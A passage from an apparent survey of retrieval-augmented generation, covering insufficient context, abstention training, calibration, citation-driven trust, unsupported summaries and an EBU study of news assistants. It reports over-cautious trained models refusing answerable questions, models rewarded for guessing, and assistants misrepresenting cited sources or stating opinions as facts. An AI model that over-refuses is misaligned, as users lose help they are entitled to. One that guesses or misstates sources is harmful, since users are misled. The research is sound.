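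The models still sometimes overstated what the text said. For example, they read "many job sites prohibit bots" and concluded that bots weren't allowed at all. A stronger judging model found an added or exaggerated claim in 17% of Claude's answers and 19% of Llama's on the parts the text covered. The study is a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person.

### From missed passages to unsupported answers

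The error rates of a retriever and a generator can be combined to estimate how many of a system's answers rest on insufficient context. Let $m$ be the share of questions for which retrieval fails, $a$ the share of insufficient cases that the generator answers, and $r$ the share of sufficient cases that it refuses. The share of all answers that rest on insufficient context is then

$$\frac{m\,a}{m\,a+(1-m)(1-r)}$$

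Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and its retriever misses the answer for 20% of them. At Qwen3-32B's rates, the generator answers 48.7% of the 200 questions with insufficient context, or about 97. It refuses 11.7% of the 800 questions with sufficient context and answers the other 706. About 97 of its 803 answers, or 12%, are therefore based on insufficient context.

The original DPR failed to retrieve the answer to 74.6% of the birthplace questions in EntityQuestions. At that rate, out of 1,000 questions, the generator would answer 363 of the 746 with insufficient context and 224 of the 254 with sufficient context, so about 62% of its answers would be based on insufficient context. The two calculations use the same instruction to abstain and differ only in the retriever.

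This calculation is an illustration that combines rates from separate experiments, and nobody has measured them together in a single system. It overestimates how often the context is sufficient, because it counts every passage that contains the answer string. A model can also answer correctly from insufficient context, although it is less likely to have learned the birthplace of someone as little known as Furset.

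### How a test can give away the label

To test whether a program can recognise insufficient context, researchers need pairs of cases that differ in sufficiency and in nothing else. Chen, Hua and Xiao illustrate the difficulty with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" and these passages:

- A: *Parasite* was directed by Bong Joon-ho.
- B: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- C: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

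If a question can be answered only with both passages A and B, deleting B makes the context insufficient, but a program could then get the label right just by counting passages. In IIRC, a benchmark of questions about incomplete texts, the number of passages alone ranked the two cases in a pair correctly 89% of the time.

Replacing B with C keeps the number of passages the same and adds a plausible but wrong year. But a replacement passage usually shares fewer important words with the question than the original did. On HotpotQA, a simple measure of this overlap ordered 94% of the pairs correctly.

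A third method keeps A and B and changes the question to "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?" The choice of question matters. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, counting shared words ordered 99% of the pairs correctly when the unanswerable question was about something unrelated, but only 57% when people had written it about the same passage, close to the 50% expected by chance.

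These clues are hard to remove completely. Chen, Hua and Xiao added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, and the overlap measure fell to 51%. A classifier that saw only the passages still ordered 74% of the pairs correctly.

### RINSE: judging sufficiency before answering

Chen, Hua and Xiao also built RINSE, a scorer that reads the question and the passages before the generator writes anything. It computes three scores:

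- Coverage measures whether the passages deal with every part of the question. RINSE cuts the question into overlapping windows of four word fragments and finds the passage that best matches each one. With only passages A and C, the part about the director's birth has no good match.
- Answer span measures whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer. A small question-answering model compares its best candidate with the option "no answer".
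- Joint reading is meant to detect answers spread over several passages. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model reads the question with the five most relevant passages. RINSE then measures how far the model's internal state points in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient cases in training.

Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE corrects for this before adding them up. For a question $q$ and a set $E$ of $|E|$ passages,

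$$s(q,E)=\sum_{r=1}^{3}\frac{h_r(q,E)-c_r(|E|)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $h_r$ is a raw score and $c_r$ the correction for the number of passages. The mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the corrected scores put all three on the same scale.

The next table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the sufficient case higher, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. In the last column, each pair consists of the BM25 and dense search results for the same question, where only one search found all the supporting passages. For Self-RAG, an earlier system, the test used the part that judges relevance.

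| Method | Average of six benchmarks | Lowest of the six | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' instructions | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.800 |
| Self-RAG | 0.746 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| RINSE's 1.5-billion-parameter model, asked "yes or no" | 0.664 | 0.500 | 0.590 |

RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question. Its lead over GPT-6 Luna nearly disappears on real search results. Luna gives only yes-or-no labels, so its score of 0.784 is roughly the average of its accuracies on sufficient and insufficient cases. This score is well below the 93% that Joren and colleagues reported for a much older model with the same instructions. The new test is probably harder, and it cut off each passage after 1,600 characters.

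A good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful decision about whether to answer. When Chen, Hua and Xiao used RINSE to block questions before they reached the 12 generators, the average share of insufficient cases answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

A check of this quality is most useful where retrieval is poor. With 1,000 questions and a 20% miss rate, blocking would prevent about 25 answers from insufficient context but lose about 62 from sufficient context. With a 74.6% miss rate, it would prevent about 93 and lose about 20. A different threshold would change these numbers.

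### SURE-RAG: checking a proposed answer

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks the evidence after the generator has proposed an answer, then labels the answer as supported, refuted or having insufficient evidence. In the *Parasite* example, passages A and B support "1969" and refute "1959", while A and C alone are insufficient evidence for "1969". The user receives the answer only if it is supported.

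Context can be sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense even when it refutes the generated answer. A and B are sufficient for the question in both of the first two cases, and "1959" is the wrong conclusion to draw from them. The generator could correct a refuted answer using the same passages, whereas insufficient context calls for another search or an abstention.

SURE-RAG first estimates how strongly each passage supports or refutes the answer, or whether it does neither. A second, simpler model then combines these estimates. Relying only on the most supportive passage would be risky because it can look convincing while another necessary fact is missing, and with averaging, several neutral passages can outweigh one clear refutation.

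Qiu and colleagues tested SURE-RAG on altered HotpotQA questions, using a score averaged over the three labels, where 1 is perfect. SURE-RAG scored 0.895, against 0.652 for averaging and 0.728 for GPT-4o as a judge. But a single network that read the question, answer and passages together scored 0.889, so the main advantage of SURE-RAG's design is that people can inspect the separate estimates. SURE-RAG's score fell to 0.837 without the retrieval scores created along with the benchmark.

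When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions it rated safest, 16% of its answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging. When answering 70% of questions, SURE-RAG had no advantage, and more than half of the answers lacked support with either method. On HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers, GPT-4o detected unsafe answers much better than SURE-RAG, scoring 0.739 against 0.334. A checker trained on carefully altered short answers may therefore not work on ordinary chatbot replies.

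### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train the generator to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by replacing the answers to 20% of its training questions with "I don't know". Even when they chose only questions with insufficient context, abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

More elaborate training can make a model abstain much more often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline first and then name the missing information or ask a clarifying question. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, another trained model, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it started from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. They conclude that the three trained models they tested had mostly learned to answer less and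 abstain more, without getting better at telling which questions they could answer.

Reward-based training can produce this excessive caution. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that a model earns its reward on an insufficient case just by abstaining, while on a sufficient case it must both decide to answer and answer correctly. The proposed remedy is to add irrelevant passages to some sufficient training cases, so that the model also learns to answer from noisy evidence. Training cases can also reveal their labels, as in the *Parasite* example. *GRACE* (2026) warns that if the insufficient cases are too easy to spot, a model learns superficial patterns instead of judging the evidence.

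Chen, Hua and Xiao object to the approach more generally. Training that rewards correct answers also rewards those the model recalls from memory when the passages don't support them. The model then learns which questions it can answer rather than when its evidence is sufficient. This objection applies less to GRACE, whose reward includes a separate term for sufficiency. Developers also have to repeat the training for every new model, and customers of a closed commercial model usually can't choose its training objective. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier studies in which learned abstention carried over poorly to new subjects and later fine-tuning weakened it.

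## Why answers sound certain when the evidence is missing

An answer without evidence usually reads just like one with evidence. "Arve Furset was born in Sandnessjøen" sounds as certain as "Arve Furset was born in Askvoll".

People would call both answers confident, but the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. It can describe the tone of the text, which is firmer in "Furset was born in Askvoll" than in "it may have been Askvoll". It can also mean the probability that the model assigns to its answer. In the earlier invented example of the original RAG formula, the generator gave "Sandnessjøen" a probability of 0.70 when given Arve Moen Bergset's biography. Finally, it can mean the confidence that the evidence justifies. Bergset's biography justifies none in that example because it contains nothing about Furset.

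A model's probability for a particular wording also differs from its probability that the answer is true. If it gives 0.5 to "Askvoll" and 0.4 to "Askvoll Municipality", it gives the right place a total probability of 0.9. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", it generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer. The only way to tell whether the number is reliable is to check it against how often many of the model's past answers were correct.

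### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of the answers a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and 60 are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and calibrated in the second. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

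$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|=\tfrac12(0.20)+\tfrac12(0)=0.10$$

A low calibration error doesn't make the probabilities useful. The system got 130 of 200 answers right, so it could give every answer a probability of 0.65 and have an error of zero, but those probabilities wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check. An average can also hide overconfidence about obscure entities. If a model gives every birthplace a probability of 0.8 and is right for 95% of famous people and 65% of an equal number of obscure ones, it looks perfectly calibrated overall.

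Language models start out fairly well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Pre-training favours calibration because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that follows. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.9 leads to an average loss of 0.76, while giving it 0.7 leads to an average loss of 0.61. Reinforcement learning optimises a different score, so it doesn't have to preserve calibration.

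### Familiar names

One explanation for confident errors is that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma and Llama models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. To find features that differed between the two groups, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal state into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on names like *12 Angry Men*, a real film, and another on invented names like "20 Angry Men".

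These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but it did make the model invent facts about a nonexistent athlete.

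Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they described in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for well-known entities suppress it. Claude replied "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess.

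This mechanism can fail because recognising a name is different from knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls such cases misfires.

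Good evidence shows that these features influence refusals, but they are only part of the explanation. The Anthropic team needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts when a model's answer will be wrong. In an older Gemma model, the best one distinguished the wrong answer from the right one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

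Neither study put retrieved passages in the prompt, so their relevance to RAG is partly a guess. If the mechanism works the same way there, the riskiest subjects are probably those the model half knows, such as Karpathy's publications, since a name as obscure as Furset's should leave the default refusal in place. Shared names could also suppress the refusal. For example, a question about Abe Lincoln the trombonist contains a name that is very familiar because of the president.

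### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a second explanation, in which models guess because training and testing reward it. Their argument starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason comes from an old estimate by Alan Turing: the share of items seen only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. For a new birthday, the model can only guess. With $sr$ for the share of facts seen once and $\delta$ for a measure of miscalibration, their bound is

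$$\text{error rate}\ge sr-\delta-\text{small corrections}$$

A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, so $\delta$ would be large. Pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and scores 64 on average.

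| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without a penalty | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses when unsure | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

Without a penalty, the model with 36 wrong answers scores highest. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

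Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which means}\quad p>t$$

The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 0.9.

The argument about scoring is mathematically sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't measure how much benchmark scores shape any real model. Developers can evidently train against the incentive, since Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Instructions can also partly override it, as Mohammadi's pilot study showed.

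*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies human raters as another source of the incentive, besides benchmarks, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which then score a language model's answers during further training, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than "I don't know". If this is right, changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

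A stronger claim is that hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' account alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues don't count an abstention as an error. The second definition is more useful for someone asking where Furset was born, because "I don't know" doesn't give them a wrong birthplace.

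### Text on the right topic

A third explanation is that passages on the right topic make a model more willing to answer even when they lack the answer. Joren and colleagues found that abstention fell when they added retrieved passages, which fits this explanation, but some of those passages did contain the answer. A cleaner test compares complete, incomplete and irrelevant passages for the same question.

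Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, made such a comparison to test CERTA, a system meant to make RAG answers reflect their uncertainty. They used 30 multiple-choice questions, each with an "I don't know" option and three contexts: a relevant one that answers the question, an incomplete one on the same topic without the sentences that answer it, and an irrelevant one that belongs to a different question. For example, one question asks how long a goldfish's memory is, and its incomplete context describes goldfish without giving the answer.

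With ordinary RAG instructions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident answer to 22 of the 30 questions with relevant context and 19 with incomplete context. Removing the answer from the context therefore made little difference. With irrelevant context, it answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs across all versions of the system. This is consistent with the idea that on-topic text makes a model more likely to answer. Mistral-Small-3.1 dropped from 19 confident answers with relevant context to 8 with incomplete context, so the effect depends on the model.

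CERTA adds an instruction to be honest about certainty and a score for how well the context fits the question, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Together, they cut GPT-4.1's confident answers on incomplete context from 19 to 6, but also cut them on relevant context from 22 to 12. Across both models and all contexts, "I don't know" answers rose from 106 with ordinary instructions to 124 with the honesty instruction alone and 149 with the score added, so the instruction alone accounted for about two fifths of the increase.

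The fall from 22 to 12 may not be a heavy loss of good answers, because only six of the 30 questions are factual, and two of those, including "What is the meaning of life?", have no definite answer. The other 24 are about preferences, morals and whether the model agrees with the user, where "I don't know" can be the best reply even with relevant context. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about factual questions such as where someone was born. Similarity is also a questionable measure of certainty, since a similar passage can lack the answer. A more complex version of CERTA, which also compares the answer with the question and the context, worked no better.

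### When search helps a model judge certainty

Good retrieval can also make a model's confidence more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to supply each label without seeing it. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. Three people without expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%, and random guessing would give 25%.

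Longer reasoning did not produce a similar gain. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning before it answered:

| Reasoning budget | Labels right |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (the maximum) | 41.7% |

With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the small early gain may be due to chance. The model's labels were also too confident, by an average of 6% without reasoning and 21% with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second test, about whether substances cause cancer, any amount of reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to about 62%.

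The gain from search is less impressive because the IPCC prints the label in brackets at the end of each statement, and the experiment didn't prevent a search from finding the original sentence with its label. The test also measures whether a model can reproduce experts' judgement of the evidence, not whether it can estimate how likely its own answers are to be right. It does show that search can help a model report the right degree of certainty when a source states it, but a biography of Furset would rarely include how certain his birthplace is.

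### What readers trust

Most readers see only a model's text, so even a well-calibrated probability doesn't help them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

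Citations also raise trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly shown answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some saw links that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw links found for other people's questions. GPT-4 wrote every answer before the program looked for links, so the citations could not have improved the text.

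People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and just hovering over a link to see its address counted as checking. When they did check random links, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Irrelevant citations can therefore raise trust when readers don't check them.

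Evidence from everyday use is similar but weaker. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers by AI systems with web search. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users' preference for an answer rose about equally with the number of supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273). A one-unit increase in either, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the preference.

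Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. For answers of similar length and content, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points, while an equal increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. The preference for more citations is therefore not universal, and expertise may weaken it.

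Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to choose the better answer, including for training. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four such judges, none of which could open the sources. The same increase in citation variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Two of the judges also strongly preferred longer answers. Training on these judges' choices could teach a model to cite more varied sources whether or not those sources support what it writes.

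## How weak retrieval produces unsupported summaries

A system needs one fact to answer where Arve Furset was born. A summary of his career might make 20 claims about his training, bands, recordings and Eurovision songs, and each needs evidence. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, about 64% of such summaries (1 − 0.95²⁰) would contain at least one unsupported claim.

A summary also has no single correct text. Two good accounts of Furset's career could choose different facts and share few words, so exact match can't score them. Abstaining is harder for the same reason. If a question asks for a birthplace and the passages don't give one, the model can report that it is missing. But almost any passage about Furset is enough to write some kind of summary, so a model has little reason to abstain even when the retriever has found very little.

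### Supported, true and complete

A claim in a summary is supported if it follows from the retrieved context, and true if it agrees with the facts. A summary as a whole is complete if it includes everything important for the reader's purpose. Importance is partly a matter of judgement, but for a given purpose people can list the key facts and check how many a summary contains.

Retrieval limits completeness directly. If $K$ is the set of key facts and $C$ the set of facts in the retrieved context, a summary that makes only supported claims satisfies

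$$\text{completeness}\le\frac{|K\cap C|}{|K|}$$

Suppose a topic has ten key facts, each in a different passage, and the retriever finds six of those passages. The summary can then contain at most six of the facts, however well the generator writes. Everything in it can still be supported and true, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that four facts are missing. The search would still count as a success under top-k accuracy.

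### Two women in one summary

An invented example shows how support and truth come apart. Elin Vargstrøm is a cellist who was born in Bodø in 1974 and studied in Oslo. She led the cello section of a chamber orchestra in Tromsø until 2022, when she left to teach in Bergen. Another Elin Vargstrøm is an accountant in Molde. A user asks for a summary of the cellist's career, and the retriever returns three passages:

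- An undated page from the orchestra's website: "The cellist Elin Vargstrøm, born in Bodø in 1974, leads the cello section of our chamber orchestra in Tromsø."
- A newspaper article from 2018: "The cellist Elin Vargstrøm may record Bach's six cello suites next year."
- A newspaper article from 2016: "A court has fined Elin Vargstrøm, 52, for tax fraud. The accountant runs a firm in Molde."

It misses an article about the cellist's move to Bergen. The generator then writes five sentences:

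| Sentence | Supported | True | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elin Vargstrøm is a cellist who was born in Bodø in 1974. | Yes | Yes | The orchestra's page gives both facts. |
| She leads the cello section of a chamber orchestra in Tromsø. | Yes | No | The page is out of date. |
| She studied in Oslo. | No | Yes | The fact comes from the model's memory. |
| In 2016 a court fined her for tax fraud. | No | No | The passage is about the accountant. |
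| She has recorded Bach's six cello suites. | No | No | The article says only that she may do so, and she never did. |

Two of the five sentences are supported, but only the first sentence is both supported and true. One of the three unsupported sentences is also true. Deleting those three would leave a fully supported summary, but one of its two sentences would be false and it would omit her studies and her teaching.

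The sentence about tax fraud would do the most harm, although every detail in it comes from an accurate article. A program that looked for matching words would find the name, the year and the offence in that article, but the sentence is about the cellist, so only a passage about the cellist can support it.

The retriever and the generator both contributed to this error. The retriever returned an article about the wrong woman, a common failure when people share a name. But the article gives an age and a profession that don't fit the cellist, so a generator that checked these details could have kept the two women apart. If the system had cut the article into shorter passages, the generator might have received only "Elin Vargstrøm, fined for tax fraud in 2016", with nothing to show that this was a different woman.

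The outdated sentence is mainly a retrieval fault, because retrieving the newer article would have corrected it. A date on the orchestra's page would also have helped, since the generator could then have written that she led the section at that time. Dropping the word "may" is purely a writing fault.

### Summaries from retrieved documents

Most early research on summarizing several documents gave the program the right documents. Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, tested what happens when a retriever has to find them. They used five collections of news articles, medical studies and scientific papers, in which each set of documents comes with a reference summary. They pooled each collection's documents and used BM25 or the dense retriever Contriever to search the pool for each original set. The query was usually the reference summary, which makes the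 search much easier than in practice.

The table shows results with BM25 on Multi-News, a collection of news articles. PRIMERA is a summarization model trained on that collection. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference.

| Model and number of documents retrieved | Retrieved documents that were right | Right documents retrieved | Score with the right documents | Change with retrieved documents |
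|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA, size of the largest set | 22% | 82% | 31.7 | −7.4 |
| PRIMERA, size of the average set | 64% | 74% | 31.7 | −2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, size of the largest set | 22% | 82% | 23.9 | −2.5 |

Retrieving more documents brought in more of the right ones but more than doubled PRIMERA's loss. Part of that loss probably arose because models at the time accepted only short inputs. The program divided the available space equally among the documents, so each irrelevant document also shortened the relevant ones. Models that accept much longer inputs shouldn't have this problem.

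People also preferred the summaries written from the right documents to those written from retrieved documents. Three annotators compared 50 pairs and, excluding ties, favored the summaries from the right documents 60 times to 23 for coverage and 69 times to 27 for informativeness.

Giorgi and colleagues deliberately introduced retrieval errors to find out which matter most. Duplicating documents made little difference, and neither did changing their order, except in one collection. Removing a few of the right documents at random lowered scores considerably. But when they removed the documents least similar to the reference first, scores barely changed until more than 60% were gone. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the reference did more damage, so the researchers recommend tuning retrieval to return fewer wrong documents, even if it misses some right ones.

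That advice works better for their score than for some readers. If the person who wrote the reference summary ignored a document, losing it doesn't lower the score, even though it may contain what a reader needs. The score also can't show whether a summary is unsupported, because a faithful summary of the wrong article scores low too, since it shares few words with the reference. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval errors make summaries worse, but not how often they lead to invented claims.

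Better retrieval didn't always produce better summaries. On one news collection, BM25 retrieved slightly better than Contriever, but the summarizer PRIMERA lost 0.9 points with BM25 and only 0.1 with Contriever. *ODSum* (2023) reports that in its test on stories, better retrievers did lead to better summaries, and summaries written from the right documents were better still.

Nobody appears to have repeated Giorgi and colleagues' experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) compares retrieval systems with models that could read the whole collection at once, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each summary gets a coverage score, a citation score and a joint score, so good citations can't make up for missing content.

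In *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues (2024) studied unsupported claims more directly by having annotators mark hallucinations word by word in nearly 18,000 responses that models had written from supplied text, including news summaries. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the responses came from three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now an earlier generation of models. Researchers still use the responses to test methods for detecting unsupported claims, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), but the responses can't show how often a current model makes such claims.

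### Errors with the right passages

A generator can also write unsupported claims when its input is complete. *HALoGEN* (2025) examines models that were given the text to summarize, without retrieval. In summaries by the stronger models, 83% of the hallucinations came from misreading that text and 17% from adding outside facts. Wrong names were a common error. Outside facts might well account for a larger share of hallucinations when the retriever has left gaps to fill.

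Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Beyond Alternative Text*, found similar errors in a system that helps blind people read scientific papers. A large model first describes each figure, table and equation and stores the descriptions and numbers as searchable records. When a reader asks a question, a retriever selects up to six records, and a small model on an ordinary laptop writes the answer.

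In a test on two papers, four small models with 0.8 to 1.7 billion parameters scored between 4 and 13 out of 18 on a paper about an AI system's performance in physics. They scored between 5 and 12 out of 18 on the paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves.

Several wrong answers came from questions where the retriever had found all the necessary evidence:

- Qwen3.5 reversed the order in which two detectors had recorded the gravitational wave, contradicting the evidence that it quoted in the same answer.
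- SmolLM2 swapped the axes of a graph that plots the speed of two black holes and the distance between them.
- Apertus gave two of three requested scores and left out the third.
- LFM2.5 drew the right general conclusion from a comparison of AI with students, then wrongly stated that the evidence contained no numbers.

The low totals also have other causes. Seven of the 72 runs timed out and one had an input that was too long, and all eight were scored as zero. The system also rejected nine answers because they contained a number that was in neither the question nor the retrieved records. This check catches some invented numbers, but it can't catch a correct number attached to the wrong thing.

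Supplying less text sometimes helped. Apertus named the wrong subjects as a system's best and worst when given six records, but answered correctly when given only two relevant sentences. A similar test with the black-hole graph is less informative, because the two sentences Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer supplied swapped the axes. The results include clear cases in which better retrieval could not have prevented the error, but they don't show how often leading models make such mistakes, because the models tested were very small and the questions were few.

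Some systems have a model condense the retrieved passages before another step uses them, which can also lose information. *RECON* (2025) reports that condensing lost information in 14 of 100 sampled cases, including dates, quantities and even the name of the person the question was about. If the condensed text leaves out which Vargstrøm the court fined, the generator can't tell from that text which one it was.

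*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) finds that hallucinations become more frequent towards the end of long summaries, and more so as the summaries get longer. A reader who checks only the opening paragraph would therefore think a summary more reliable than it is.

### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of these problems in public products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, then rated 2,709 answers.

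They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a problem in 31% of answers, including claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no sources at all. Accuracy was a problem in 20%, and missing context in 14%. These figures overlap because an answer could have several problems.

Gemini's answers were about as accurate as those of the other three assistants but much harder to verify. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72%, compared with 15% to 24% for the others. The wording of the questions may have contributed to this, since each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to any of its pages.

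After Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, several assistants still answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, apparently for different reasons. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which didn't contain the claim, so its answer may have come from memory. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so it evidently had the information it needed but failed to draw the conclusion. Gemini cited no source, so it's impossible to tell where its answer came from.

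The EBU report distinguishes outdated sources from current sources that an assistant misrepresented. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. This is a retrieval fault, although a generator that took account of the article's date could have avoided the error. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited makes clear the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking, so Gemini had the right evidence but misrepresented it.

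Missing evidence can also lead to a false inference. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB. It concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one, although GPB had neither confirmed nor denied it.

In other cases, the retrieved sources represented only one side. Gemini answered a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president using two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Neither the answer nor its sources mentioned the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. Such an answer can be fully supported by its sources and still mislead by omission, and rewriting it from the same pages would not supply the missing fact.

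Assistants also presented opinions as facts, much as the Vargstrøm summary dropped the word "may". Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview in which a Czech politician expressed that view. The journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of answers.

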